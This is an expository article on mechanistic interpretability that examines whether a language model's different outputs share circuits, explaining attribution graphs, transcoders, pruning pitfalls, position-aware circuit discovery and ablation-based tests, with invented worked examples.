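# Shared or Separate Circuits for a Language Model's Outputs, and How to Test the Difference

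## What it means for outputs to share a circuit

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. It uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out which computations inside the network produce the scores. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that they think produces one particular behaviour. They tend to trace it for one output at a time. But a model has many possible outputs for any prompt, and finding the circuit for one doesn't show whether the same circuit produces the others.

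*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small 18-layer model at the AI company Anthropic, given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", put 65% of its probability on "basketball". The model also gave a score to "football" and every other token in its vocabulary. If it keeps writing, it produces more words after "basketball", and it can also be given the same sentence about a tennis player. It is too crude to say either that all these outputs follow from a single mechanism that works out the sport, or that each output has its own unrelated mechanism. This is partly because "shared" has several meanings and partly because the design of the network rules some of them out before anyone runs an experiment.

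### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one vector for each token's place in the text, called its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position its residual stream. Each part of a layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An addition stays in the sum unless a later part cancels it.

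Layers contain attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head working at one position reads information from the streams at earlier positions and adds it to the stream at its own. An MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network) works on one position at a time. A head or a whole MLP block is called a component. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a large component plays many unrelated roles across different texts, so they prefer to describe the computation in features, which are directions or learned units that become active on a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of a sport. A node is one component or one feature at one position, and its activation is the value it takes in a given run.

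"Circuit" has had more than one definition, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) recounts. Elhage and colleagues used the word for certain products of a single attention head's weight matrices. The definition in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) is more useful for comparing outputs. It treats the model as a graph in which each node connects to every node it can influence, and a circuit as a sparse part of that graph. A circuit is faithful to a behaviour if the behaviour survives when the researcher switches off everything outside the circuit.

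At the top of the stack come the scores. Write r for the final residual vector at the last position of the prompt. The model holds one output direction u_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the token's raw score, its logit, is

logit_i = u_i · r

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. (A normalisation step rescales r just before this. Elhage and colleagues leave it out, because up to a varying scale factor one can fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

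### Which outputs to compare

An output is a token that the model can produce at a given position, scored by its logit or log probability. "Basketball" and "football" are rival tokens that compete for the same position, and one run of the model scores both. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) observe in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* that circuit analysts usually fix a prompt and a target output in advance, so the resulting circuit holds for that pair and the rival tokens go unexamined.

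"Basketball" and the word after it are successive tokens, so the model produces them at different positions, and the first is already part of the text when the model scores the second. Less research covers comparisons between successive tokens. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that almost all mechanistic interpretability research studies tasks with a single output token.

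When one prompt names Jordan and another names a tennis player, the model runs separately on each prompt to produce the two outputs. Researchers usually collect hundreds of similar prompts, average each connection's importance over all of them and return one circuit. Rai and colleagues object that this procedure assumes that the model handles every prompt in the collection the same way, which it should instead establish. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by several research groups, call graphs for single prompts "execution traces" because such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

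Some studies combine these comparisons. Cho and colleagues, for example, sample many complete answers to one question. At the first point where two answers differ, their tokens are alternatives for the same position. After that, each token depends on the earlier tokens in its own answer. A difference between the answers can come from either that first choice of token or the different contexts that follow it.

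### Four meanings of "shared"

In the weakest sense, two outputs share a circuit when the same weights produce them. A trained model applies the same weights at every position of every prompt, so this is true of any two of its outputs and uninformative about any particular behaviour. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, use the potentially confusing term "circuit sharing" for an effect of training in which a feature that helps at one position also appears at others because the same weights are applied there. Two outputs can show circuit sharing in this sense without having any activations in common.

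A more informative claim is that two outputs use the same component or feature, but with a separate activation for each. A head in layer 10 runs at position 7 and again at position 8, on different inputs, and produces two activations. Deleting the head everywhere may impair both outputs, while changing its activation at position 7 alone may impair only one. Most automatic methods for finding circuits cannot distinguish these cases because they give each component or connection a single score for the whole text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect of ignoring position in the small model GPT-2. They ranked connections by importance in two ways, one letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel and the other preventing it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only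 3.9% when the same ranking method was applied to different subsets of the data. The method behind *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also ignores position. A follow-up check in that paper found 64–74% of the attribution at the position where the model makes its prediction, which leaves at least a quarter spread over earlier positions, where two outputs might use the same connection in different places.

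An even stronger claim is that one activation, at one position, enters the computation of several outputs. Such an activation is a shared node, and people usually mean this kind of sharing when they say that a model works something out once and then uses the result. The strongest claim is that the outputs share the whole path from the prompt to the score.

All of these claims except the first also depend on the unit of description. For example, saying that two outputs share a feature is a much stronger claim than saying that they share an MLP block. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, once in heads and MLP blocks and once in single neurons of the MLP blocks. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks shared most of their components, even for unrelated tasks, while the circuits of neurons overlapped only between closely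 related tasks. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components but more than 229,000 neurons, so it is not surprising that the same components appear in many circuits.

### What the architecture settles in advance

For rival tokens, the formula for the logits already answers part of the question. Both scores come from the same r. The only thing that belongs to "basketball" alone is its output direction, and the same goes for "football". Since r is a sum, one can split the logit into contributions. If the starting vector is x and component c adds w_c at the last position, then, normalisation aside,

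logit_i = u_i · x + Σ_c (u_i · w_c)

So separate circuits for two rival outputs must mean that different parts of the model write different directions into r, one aligned with u_basketball and the other with u_football.

In an invented example with three-number vectors, u_basketball is (1, 1, 0), u_football is (1, 0, 1) and u_Tuesday is (0, 0, 0). Part A writes (3, 0, 0), part B writes (0, 2, 0) and part C writes (0, 0, 1). Their sum, r, is (3, 2, 1), which gives logits of 5 for "basketball", 4 for "football" and 0 for "Tuesday". Removing A lowers the logits of both sports by 3. Removing B lowers only "basketball", to 3, and removing C lowers only "football", also to 3. The two sports therefore share A but not B or C, even though all three parts write to r. Finding that two rival outputs both depend on r thus doesn't show that they share a circuit.

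The example also shows why the choice of score matters. Removing B leaves the logit of "football" at 4 but raises its probability from about 27% to about 72%, because softmax divides a fixed total among the tokens. Anyone who looked only at probabilities or their logarithms would conclude that B acts on "football". Logits can mislead too, because a part that raises all of them equally changes no probability. This is one reason to measure each logit against the average over the vocabulary, as Cho and colleagues do. A part can also have real effects on rival outputs in opposite directions. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for the Jordan prompt, features related to basketball raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football", so both outputs depend on these nodes, with opposite signs.

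Successive tokens face stricter limits. At each layer, a position can use only the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) points out that a transformer has already computed high-level representations of the earlier text, but its lower layers cannot use them for the next word. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) identifies two channels from one position to later ones. The first is attention, which passes information only from a lower layer to a higher one. The second is the emitted token, which re-enters at the bottom layer and carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

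The last layer's output at one position therefore affects other positions only by determining which token comes out. The path to "basketball" ends in the final vector above "of", and the path to the next word ends one position later, so successive tokens cannot share a complete path. They can share part of one if the sharing starts early enough. In an 18-layer model, a result that first appears in layer 15 at one position can help later positions only from layer 16 on. If lower layers at those positions need the result, the model has to compute it again. The two outputs then use the same part of the model in separate computations instead of sharing one activation. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on two-step questions in which models resolved the first step in too late a layer to complete the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures.

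Two outputs can easily seem to share a node when the later one only depends on the token the model has already written. Suppose a researcher suppresses a feature, and the model writes "football" instead of "basketball" and then continues differently. The later words may have changed only because the text before them changed, even if the model didn't use the feature to produce them. To rule this out, the researcher feeds the model the same fixed words with and without suppressing the feature.

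These limits hold for standard transformers. Fan and colleagues built a variant that merges the vectors of all layers at a position into a memory that every layer can read at later positions. Tirosh and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1 billion parameters that pass on each token along with the model's probabilities for its top 1,024 candidates. In these models, the last layer's computation at one position reaches the next, and the candidates that were not chosen become part of the input.

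In a standard transformer, an activation at an early position can also belong only to a later output. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations of why later predictions can draw on earlier activations. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be those that later ones need, so both outputs use the same node. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something of no use to the present prediction because it will lower the error later, so a purely pre-cached activation serves only the later output.

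To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models with a "myopic" method that prevents later errors from shaping what the model computes at earlier positions. In one artificial task, the model received a random number at each position and had to return either that number or a sum of sines of the ten preceding numbers. Ordinary two-layer models learned to compute each sine as soon as its number arrived. When the sum was required only 1% of the time, their normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers therefore pre-cache when the task demands it. On natural text, small models of the GPT-2 class lost little from myopic training, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but the loss was no longer negligible in the larger Pythia 2.8B. These results are averages over a large amount of text and do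 not establish how a model handles any particular sentence.

A language model processes each prompt in a separate run, and no activation passes from one run to another. If two prompts open with the same words, their activations over those words are identical, because later text cannot influence earlier positions. Beyond that opening, the outputs can share a circuit only in the sense that the same components or features perform the computation in each run. The researcher then has to decide which positions in the prompts correspond. Haklay and colleagues do this by labelling stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

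| Meaning of "shared" | Rival tokens | Successive tokens | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | always | always | always |
| Same part, used afresh | does not arise: each part runs once for both | possible | possible |
| One activation, several outputs | always true of r, open for everything before it | possible, through attention | only over identical opening words |
| Same whole path | possible up to r | impossible | only as matching nodes in separate runs |

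### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Two outputs may depend on one shared circuit, on separate circuits, or on a shared part followed by a separate part for each output. These three hypotheses predict different results when a researcher disturbs a node, say by setting its activation to zero, and scores both outputs.

If one circuit produces both "basketball" and "football", disturbing any node that matters for "basketball" also changes the logit of "football". Across many nodes, the two effects should be correlated. If the circuits are separate, disturbing a node that matters for one output doesn't change the logit of the other. If the circuits share an early part but have separate ends, disturbing nodes in earlier layers changes both logits, while disturbing some nodes in later layers changes only one. When the outputs are successive tokens, the separate ends are at different positions.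 When they come from different prompts, the researcher disturbs the matching node in each run.

Disturbing one node is seldom enough to choose among the three hypotheses; it takes several nodes at different depths. If disturbing a node changes both outputs, that is evidence against separate circuits, but it fits both one shared circuit and a shared part with separate ends. Even that evidence may be weak, because a disturbance large enough to wreck the model changes every output. If only "basketball" changes, that is evidence against complete sharing, but it fits the other two hypotheses.

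The outputs alone don't show whether they share a circuit. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions, then compared the answers by meaning and by the estimated contribution of each feature in the prompt. Answers with the same meaning sometimes drew on different features, and similar features sometimes contributed to answers with different meanings. Because the contributions are linear estimates, these results don't demonstrate separate circuits, but they are evidence against assuming that "basketball" and "hoops" must come from the same circuit.

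A circuit's faithfulness on two tasks does not prove that they share a mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 means none of the behaviour is left, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the circuits extracted for each task alone. But the circuit extracted for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the one for addition, 55% only to the one for boxes and 2% to neither. Keeping such a circuit whole and deleting the rest of the model cannot reveal that it contains two mechanisms. Revealing that requires disturbing part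 of the circuit, such as the 15% of connections found only for addition, and scoring both tasks.

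## What it shows when attribution paths meet at one node

To find out which parts of a model produced an output, researchers often draw an attribution graph, which maps how much each active part contributed to that output on one prompt. Paths traced back from two outputs, such as "basketball" and "football", can meet at the same node for many reasons, some of which come from the way researchers draw the graph. A shared node is therefore not enough to show that the two outputs share a circuit.

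### Building the graph

MLP blocks are the first obstacle, because their output is not a simple sum of effects that can be divided among the inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as an MLP block and reproduces its output with a small number of active features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP outputs while using few features at once. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

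Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which by itself is a rough copy of the original. On test prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the copy chose the same next token only 50% of the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore run the original model, record the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and add these errors to the copy as fixed quantities. They also fix the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which set how much each head takes from each earlier position, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt exactly. This match follows from the construction, so it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

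The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the outputs. With attention frozen, the effect of one node on the next is linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If s has an activation of 4 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, the edge contributes 2. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold applies, and the edges into an output add up to its logit.

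Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph and keep the nodes with the most influence on the chosen output. Much of a node's influence may pass through long chains of other nodes. To count these chains, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. This gives a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so A² holds the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum:

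B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph has several outputs, the researchers average their rows of B, weighting each output by its probability. They then rank the nodes by this score and, by default, keep the top ones that together hold 80% of the total. A similar step removes weak edges. What remains is typically about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

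### A worked example

An invented graph has one prompt token x, two features m and n, an error node e and two outputs. The token is each feature's only input. Output 1 gets 70% of its input from m, 20% from n and 10% from e. Output 2 gets 10% from m, 80% from n and 10% from e. The model gives output 1 a probability of 0.8 and output 2 a probability of 0.2, so the combined score of m is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58.

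| Node | Influence on output 1 | Influence on output 2 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (token) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| m (feature) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| n (feature) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| e (error) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Output 2 barely uses feature m, but the merged graph seems to show that both outputs depend mainly on it, because m ranks highest among the features and has an edge to each output. Pruning makes the graph more misleading. The scores add up to 1.90, and x and m account for 78% of that. Adding n would bring the share to 95%, over the 80% limit, so the default pruning deletes n, the source of most of output 2, and leaves m as the only feature in the graph.

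Averaging by probability makes sense for explaining what the model is likely to write next. For comparing outputs it is a mistake, because an unlikely output hardly counts. A comparison needs a separate row of B for each output. These rows have a convenient interpretation. If one follows an output's edges backwards until every path ends at a token or an error node, the strengths of all these paths add up to 1, and the entry in B is the share that runs through a given node:

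share_i(m) = B(i, m) = (weight of paths to output i that pass through m) / (weight of all paths to output i)

For m, the shares are 0.70 and 0.10. The smaller share is the better measure of how much the two outputs' paths meet there, because the larger one could belong to a node that only one output uses. Computing the shares before pruning is also important. In one graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues went from 236 nodes to 55 and then to 27 by lowering the pruning threshold. With so few nodes left, two outputs' paths may meet only because few other routes remain.

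### The choice of target

Many studies trace the difference between two outputs instead of tracing each one. Haklay and colleagues describe the typical target as the logit of a correct completion minus that of a slightly different, incorrect one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used log probabilities. They gave the small model Pythia-70M beginnings such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and traced the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". This equals the difference between the logits, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from both.

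A circuit for the difference between two logits leaves out whatever raises both equally, so the outputs can look as if they have nothing in common even when a large shared part makes both likely. Suppose a node raises both logits by 2. It contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to the difference, so the circuit leaves it out. Yet it multiplies the odds of each token against any token whose logit it doesn't change by e², or about 7.4. In the teacher example, a feature that favoured verbs in general would be left out for the same reason.

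Absolute values cause the opposite mistake. A node that raises output 1 by 2 and lowers output 2 by 2 contributes 4 to the difference, but in a graph with absolute weights it looks the same as a node that raises both by 2. The graph for the Jordan prompt has both kinds of node, because it contains basketball features as well as general sport features that raise the logits of several sports. Tracing each logit separately and keeping the signs avoids both mistakes.

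### Why paths meet anyway

Paths in separate, signed graphs can still meet at the same node for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study. One reason is that every path starts from the same prompt unless it starts at an error node. In the invented graph, 90% of each output's path weight runs through the token x, although the outputs rely on different features.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, illustrate how large this common background can be. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) with 12 paragraphs on different topics. They then compared eight queries, each aimed at one paragraph, with a neutral request to write a few sentences. Of all the attribution that came from the system prompt, the paragraph with the assistant's name supplied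 20.2% under the neutral request and 22.0% when the user asked for the name. The paragraph on marine biology went from 13.8% to 14.1% when the user asked about fish near coral reefs. The relevant paragraph's share rose in all eight cases, but always by less than 2 percentage points. Graphs for any two of these queries would therefore converge heavily, and nearly all of that convergence would also appear with the neutral request.

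The same idea applies to outputs. Suppose that 60% of the path weight for "basketball" and 55% of that for "football" runs through one node. If the figure for "Tuesday" is also 55%, the node probably isn't specific to sports.

Some background features stay active throughout a certain kind of prompt, such as one for "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues often leave these out of their simplified diagrams as "boring" but necessary. Two answers may both depend on such a feature, which makes it a shared node in the strict sense. But every other answer to a maths problem would depend on it too, so it doesn't explain how the model arrived at either one. Methods that compare two prompts can leave these features out entirely. Marks and colleagues estimate a node's effect by multiplying the change in its activation from one prompt to the other by the target's sensitivity to that activation.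 A feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, so it can be a prominent meeting point in an attribution graph but absent from a circuit for the same behaviour.

Researchers can also create a meeting point by hand. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles into supernodes, because single features are often too narrow to describe a step of the computation. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature was active on only some of them, and features from larger transcoders tended to be narrower. A researcher could still draw a "say 'during'" box in the diagram for each prompt, and a reader would take it for one shared node. This can also happen within a single prompt. If a box holds two features, one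 feeding only output 1 and the other only output 2, the box has edges to both outputs but contains no shared node.

There is no single correct way to group features into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared two groupings for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. A human annotator had put 21 features into five supernodes, while their automatic method put 458 into eight. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to the same question about cities in the other 49 states by suppressing each state's features and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic grouping of the Texas features and for 38 with the human one. Very different groupings can therefore be about equally useful, so whether two outputs meet at one supernode depends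 partly on the choice of grouping.

The cross-layer transcoder itself merges some steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but a single node now stands for work that the model may spread over many layers. Two outputs that use different stages of this work would appear to use the same node.

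Error nodes are the least informative places for paths to meet. Each one contains whatever the features failed to capture at one layer and position, so two outputs may use unrelated parts of the same error. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Haiku's. In a graph for a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. The errors can't be ignored, because the model depends on what they contain. Marks and colleagues keep error nodes in their circuits, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

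### Adding up over positions

An attribution graph for one prompt usually has a separate node for each position, but methods that combine many prompts often merge the positions. For texts without a common template, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over all positions before averaging over the texts. A feature that affects output 1 from one position and output 2 from another then becomes a single node that affects both, so a shared node in the combined graph is not evidence that the outputs share an activation.

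Der and colleagues go further to handle long conversations. They average the model's activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and give each feature one node per turn. In their example, this reduces the number of nodes for a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens from 128,000 to about 5,000. However, two paths that meet at such a node may have come through different words of the message.

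Position-aware circuit discovery is a response to this problem. Haklay and colleagues start from a common estimate of how much an edge from u to v matters to a target M:

g(u→v) ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the activation of u on the prompt, z*_u is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and ∇_v M measures how strongly M responds to changes in the input of v. Adding up these scores over positions can cancel real effects, as their rankings for GPT-2 showed. It can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. When they ranked edges by the largest score at any position instead of the sum of absolute scores, the top 1% differed by 17.5%, again far more than the 3.6% difference between subsets of the data.

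Their own method scores each edge separately at each position. For each pair of positions that a head connects, it also includes three edges between them, which go through the query (computed at the later position and matched against keys), the key (computed at the earlier position) and the value (the information copied from the earlier position). They tested the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those that ignore position, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

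Haklay and colleagues still assume some sharing, because they add up the scores within each labelled stretch of text they use to match prompts of different lengths. Their results therefore depend on how they divide the text. One automatic scheme put all four digits of the first year into one stretch, and its small circuits were less faithful than those of a scheme that separated the first two digits from the last two.

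### What frozen attention leaves out

With attention frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why the head attended there. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku answered "B", and the original graph traced this to the "B" in the list of options but did not show why the model chose B over A or C. Graphs for the three letters would presumably each lead back to a different letter in the prompt, so the outputs would look separate even if the model chooses among them with a single search for the correct option.

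Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head's score for a position, before softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern, depends on two residual vectors: one at the position from which the head looks and one at the position it may look at. If both vectors are sums of features with activations a and directions v, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

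score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_i · W_QK v_j) + remaining terms

Here i runs over the features on the query side, j runs over those on the key side, and W_QK is a matrix made from the head's weights. The remaining terms involve constants and reconstruction errors. The terms of this sum, called QK attributions, show which pairs of features made the head attend to a position. For each edge in the graph, the researchers also calculated head loadings, the amount each head carried.

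The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore connected only adjacent layers, using sparse autoencoders trained at every layer to break the residual stream down into features. In exchange, they gave up the linear treatment of the MLP blocks. In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carried the answer attended to option B because of its "correct answer" features. The model seems to mark the correct option and then attend to the marked option, a step that could serve all three letters.

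Two attribution paths can also meet at one node but run through different attention heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the path back from the answer led to features on the word "banana", many of them generic features for nouns. These features varied somewhat between the prompts, but the head loadings, not this variation, accounted for the opposite answers. One group of heads carried the information from "banana" in the yellow case, and another group carried it in the red case. Yellow and banana features together raised the first group's attention scores and lowered the second group's, while red and banana features did the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". A graph without head loadings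 would show only that both answers trace back to "banana".

QK attributions are also incomplete. Whether a head attends to one position depends on its scores for all the others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to search by hand for what keeps the head from attending to those other positions.

### From a meeting point to a test

A node is a good candidate for a shared node if it has a large share of the path weight for each of two outputs and a much smaller share for a control output. Influence scores are a reasonable way to choose candidates because they predict the effects of deleting features better than direct edges do, but they are a poor guide to what a node does.

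Birardi and Paulo showed this by extending their experiment to 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. For each pair, they suppressed features for the first state, amplified features for the second and checked whether the model switched to the second state's capital. The switch worked for 72.8% of pairs with supernodes labelled by concept, 4.2% with the most influential nodes, matched to the same total influence, and 0.7% with random features. The comparison somewhat favours the labelled supernodes, because the 72.8% counts the best of seven combinations for each pair. But in the smaller test with Texas, the most influential nodes worked for at most 6 of 49 states, even with up to 2.93 times as much influence as the labelled supernodes. One plausible reason is that many of the most influential nodes are used for any question about a capital and don't distinguish one state from another.

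A large share also doesn't establish that an output needs the node. The graph describes one undisturbed run, and the model may have a bypass, or even a second circuit for the same computation, that contributed little to that run. Kamath and colleagues probably found a bypass with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". To prevent this completion, they had to change what roughly 3–10% of the heads read from the first "Sally". When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that originally attended elsewhere takes over. Such a head would hardly appear in the original graph.

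A small share does not prove independence, because the graph leaves out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names in Haiku keep "can't answer" features inactive. Removing a name feature could activate the "can't answer" features and lower the logits of several possible answers at once, through paths missing from the graph.

In the invented graph, m's share was 70% for output 1 and 10% for output 2. If its edges are positive and the graph describes the model correctly, removing m should lower output 1's logit substantially and output 2's only slightly. If both logits fall by the same large amount, the graph is probably missing a path from m to output 2. If neither falls, the model probably has a bypass around m.

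## How to test whether one node serves every output

An attribution graph can suggest that several outputs depend on one node. To check this, a researcher changes the node's activation during a run and measures the effect on each output. The result can be hard to interpret because a change that damages the whole model also lowers every output. Conversely, removing a node that the model normally uses may have no effect if other components compensate.

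### Outputs, node and intervention

The first step is to choose the outputs and score each one separately, because an average can hide large differences between them. If removing a node changes three scores by −2.0, −0.1 and 0, the average is −0.7, which looks like a moderate effect on all three. For tokens that compete for the same position, the safest score is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For successive tokens, which don't compete with each other, log probabilities work well.

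Suppose a model continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball. He runs down the court and shoots at the hoop." (This continuation and all the numbers given for it below are invented.) The researcher wants to compare the outputs "basketball", "court" and "hoop". The model predicts "basketball" at the position of "of", so only a node at or before "of" can serve all three. The researcher picks a basketball feature in a middle layer at "Jordan" and changes it only there, to test a single activation.

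The next step is to intervene on the node. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that draws attribution graphs and runs interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user specifies a layer, a position, a feature and a new value for the feature's activation. In one example, on the Jordan prompt, the library sets feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to 5.0. It then returns the new logits and the other features' new activations. Because the logits cover every token, one run per node is enough to compare the effects on rival tokens.

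A researcher can ablate the node, steer it or patch in its value from another prompt. Ablation is the usual starting point, but its effect can depend on the value that replaces the node's output. A sparse feature is inactive on most text, so zero is an ordinary value for it. An attention head may never output exactly zero in normal use, and later layers can react to the unusual input instead of to the missing information. The head's average output on similar prompts is often a better replacement. Ameisen and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method considerably altered measures of a circuit's faithfulness. This is a reason to check that a result holds with both zero and the average.

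### The effect table

Each cell of the effect table contains the change in one output when the researcher changes one node:

Δ_i(n) = score_i(with n changed) − score_i(with n unchanged)

For the invented example, the table might look like this. The scores are log probabilities, and the control is the word "the" before "court", since "the" isn't specific to basketball.

| Node removed | "basketball" | "court" | "hoop" | "the" (control) |
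|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball feature at "Jordan" | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| "Name a sport" feature at "of" | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention head at "Jordan" | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Random features at "Jordan", average | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A change of −1.9 divides a token's probability by about 6.7. Removing the basketball feature lowers all three outputs by roughly this much and barely changes the control, which suggests that the outputs share this node. The "name a sport" feature seems to serve only "basketball". Removing the attention head lowers all three outputs and the control equally, so the most likely explanation is general damage to the model.

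The control token's log probability must be able to change noticeably. If the control token "the" starts with a probability of 99% and its logit falls by 2 while all others stay the same, its log probability falls by only 0.06. For a token that starts at 30%, the same fall in logit lowers the log probability by 1.70. A control with a starting probability near 100% can therefore make general damage look like a specific effect. The researcher should choose controls whose starting probabilities are similar to those of the outputs, or compare logits as well.

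Measuring unrelated outputs shows whether the node's effect is specific, but not whether removing any other node would have done the same. Testing that requires removing random nodes that match the candidate in layer, position and typical activation. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control for features that respond to a single word and its variants, comparing each with a random feature from the same sparse autoencoder that had an average activation within a factor of two of its own. Removing the single-word features lowered the logit of their word more than removing the random ones did in 178 of 208 layers tested across five models, after a correction for the number of tests.

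A claim that one node serves every output requires the candidate to have a larger effect than the random nodes on each output separately. Suppose the candidate is a feature, and the researcher also removes 99 random features and ranks all 100 by their effect on each output. If the candidate ranked first for "basketball" and "court" but fortieth for "hoop", that would be evidence of sharing between only the first two outputs.

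### Varying the strength

An intervention at a single strength can be too weak to show an effect or strong enough to disrupt the model. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". They reversed the sign of each active feature in a supernode, a stronger change than setting it to zero. Reversing the supernode for saying an A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG", but setting it to minus five times its original activation had a clear effect. This supernode contained one feature, while the one for saying a D first contained six, so using the same multiplier on two nodes does not test them equally strongly.

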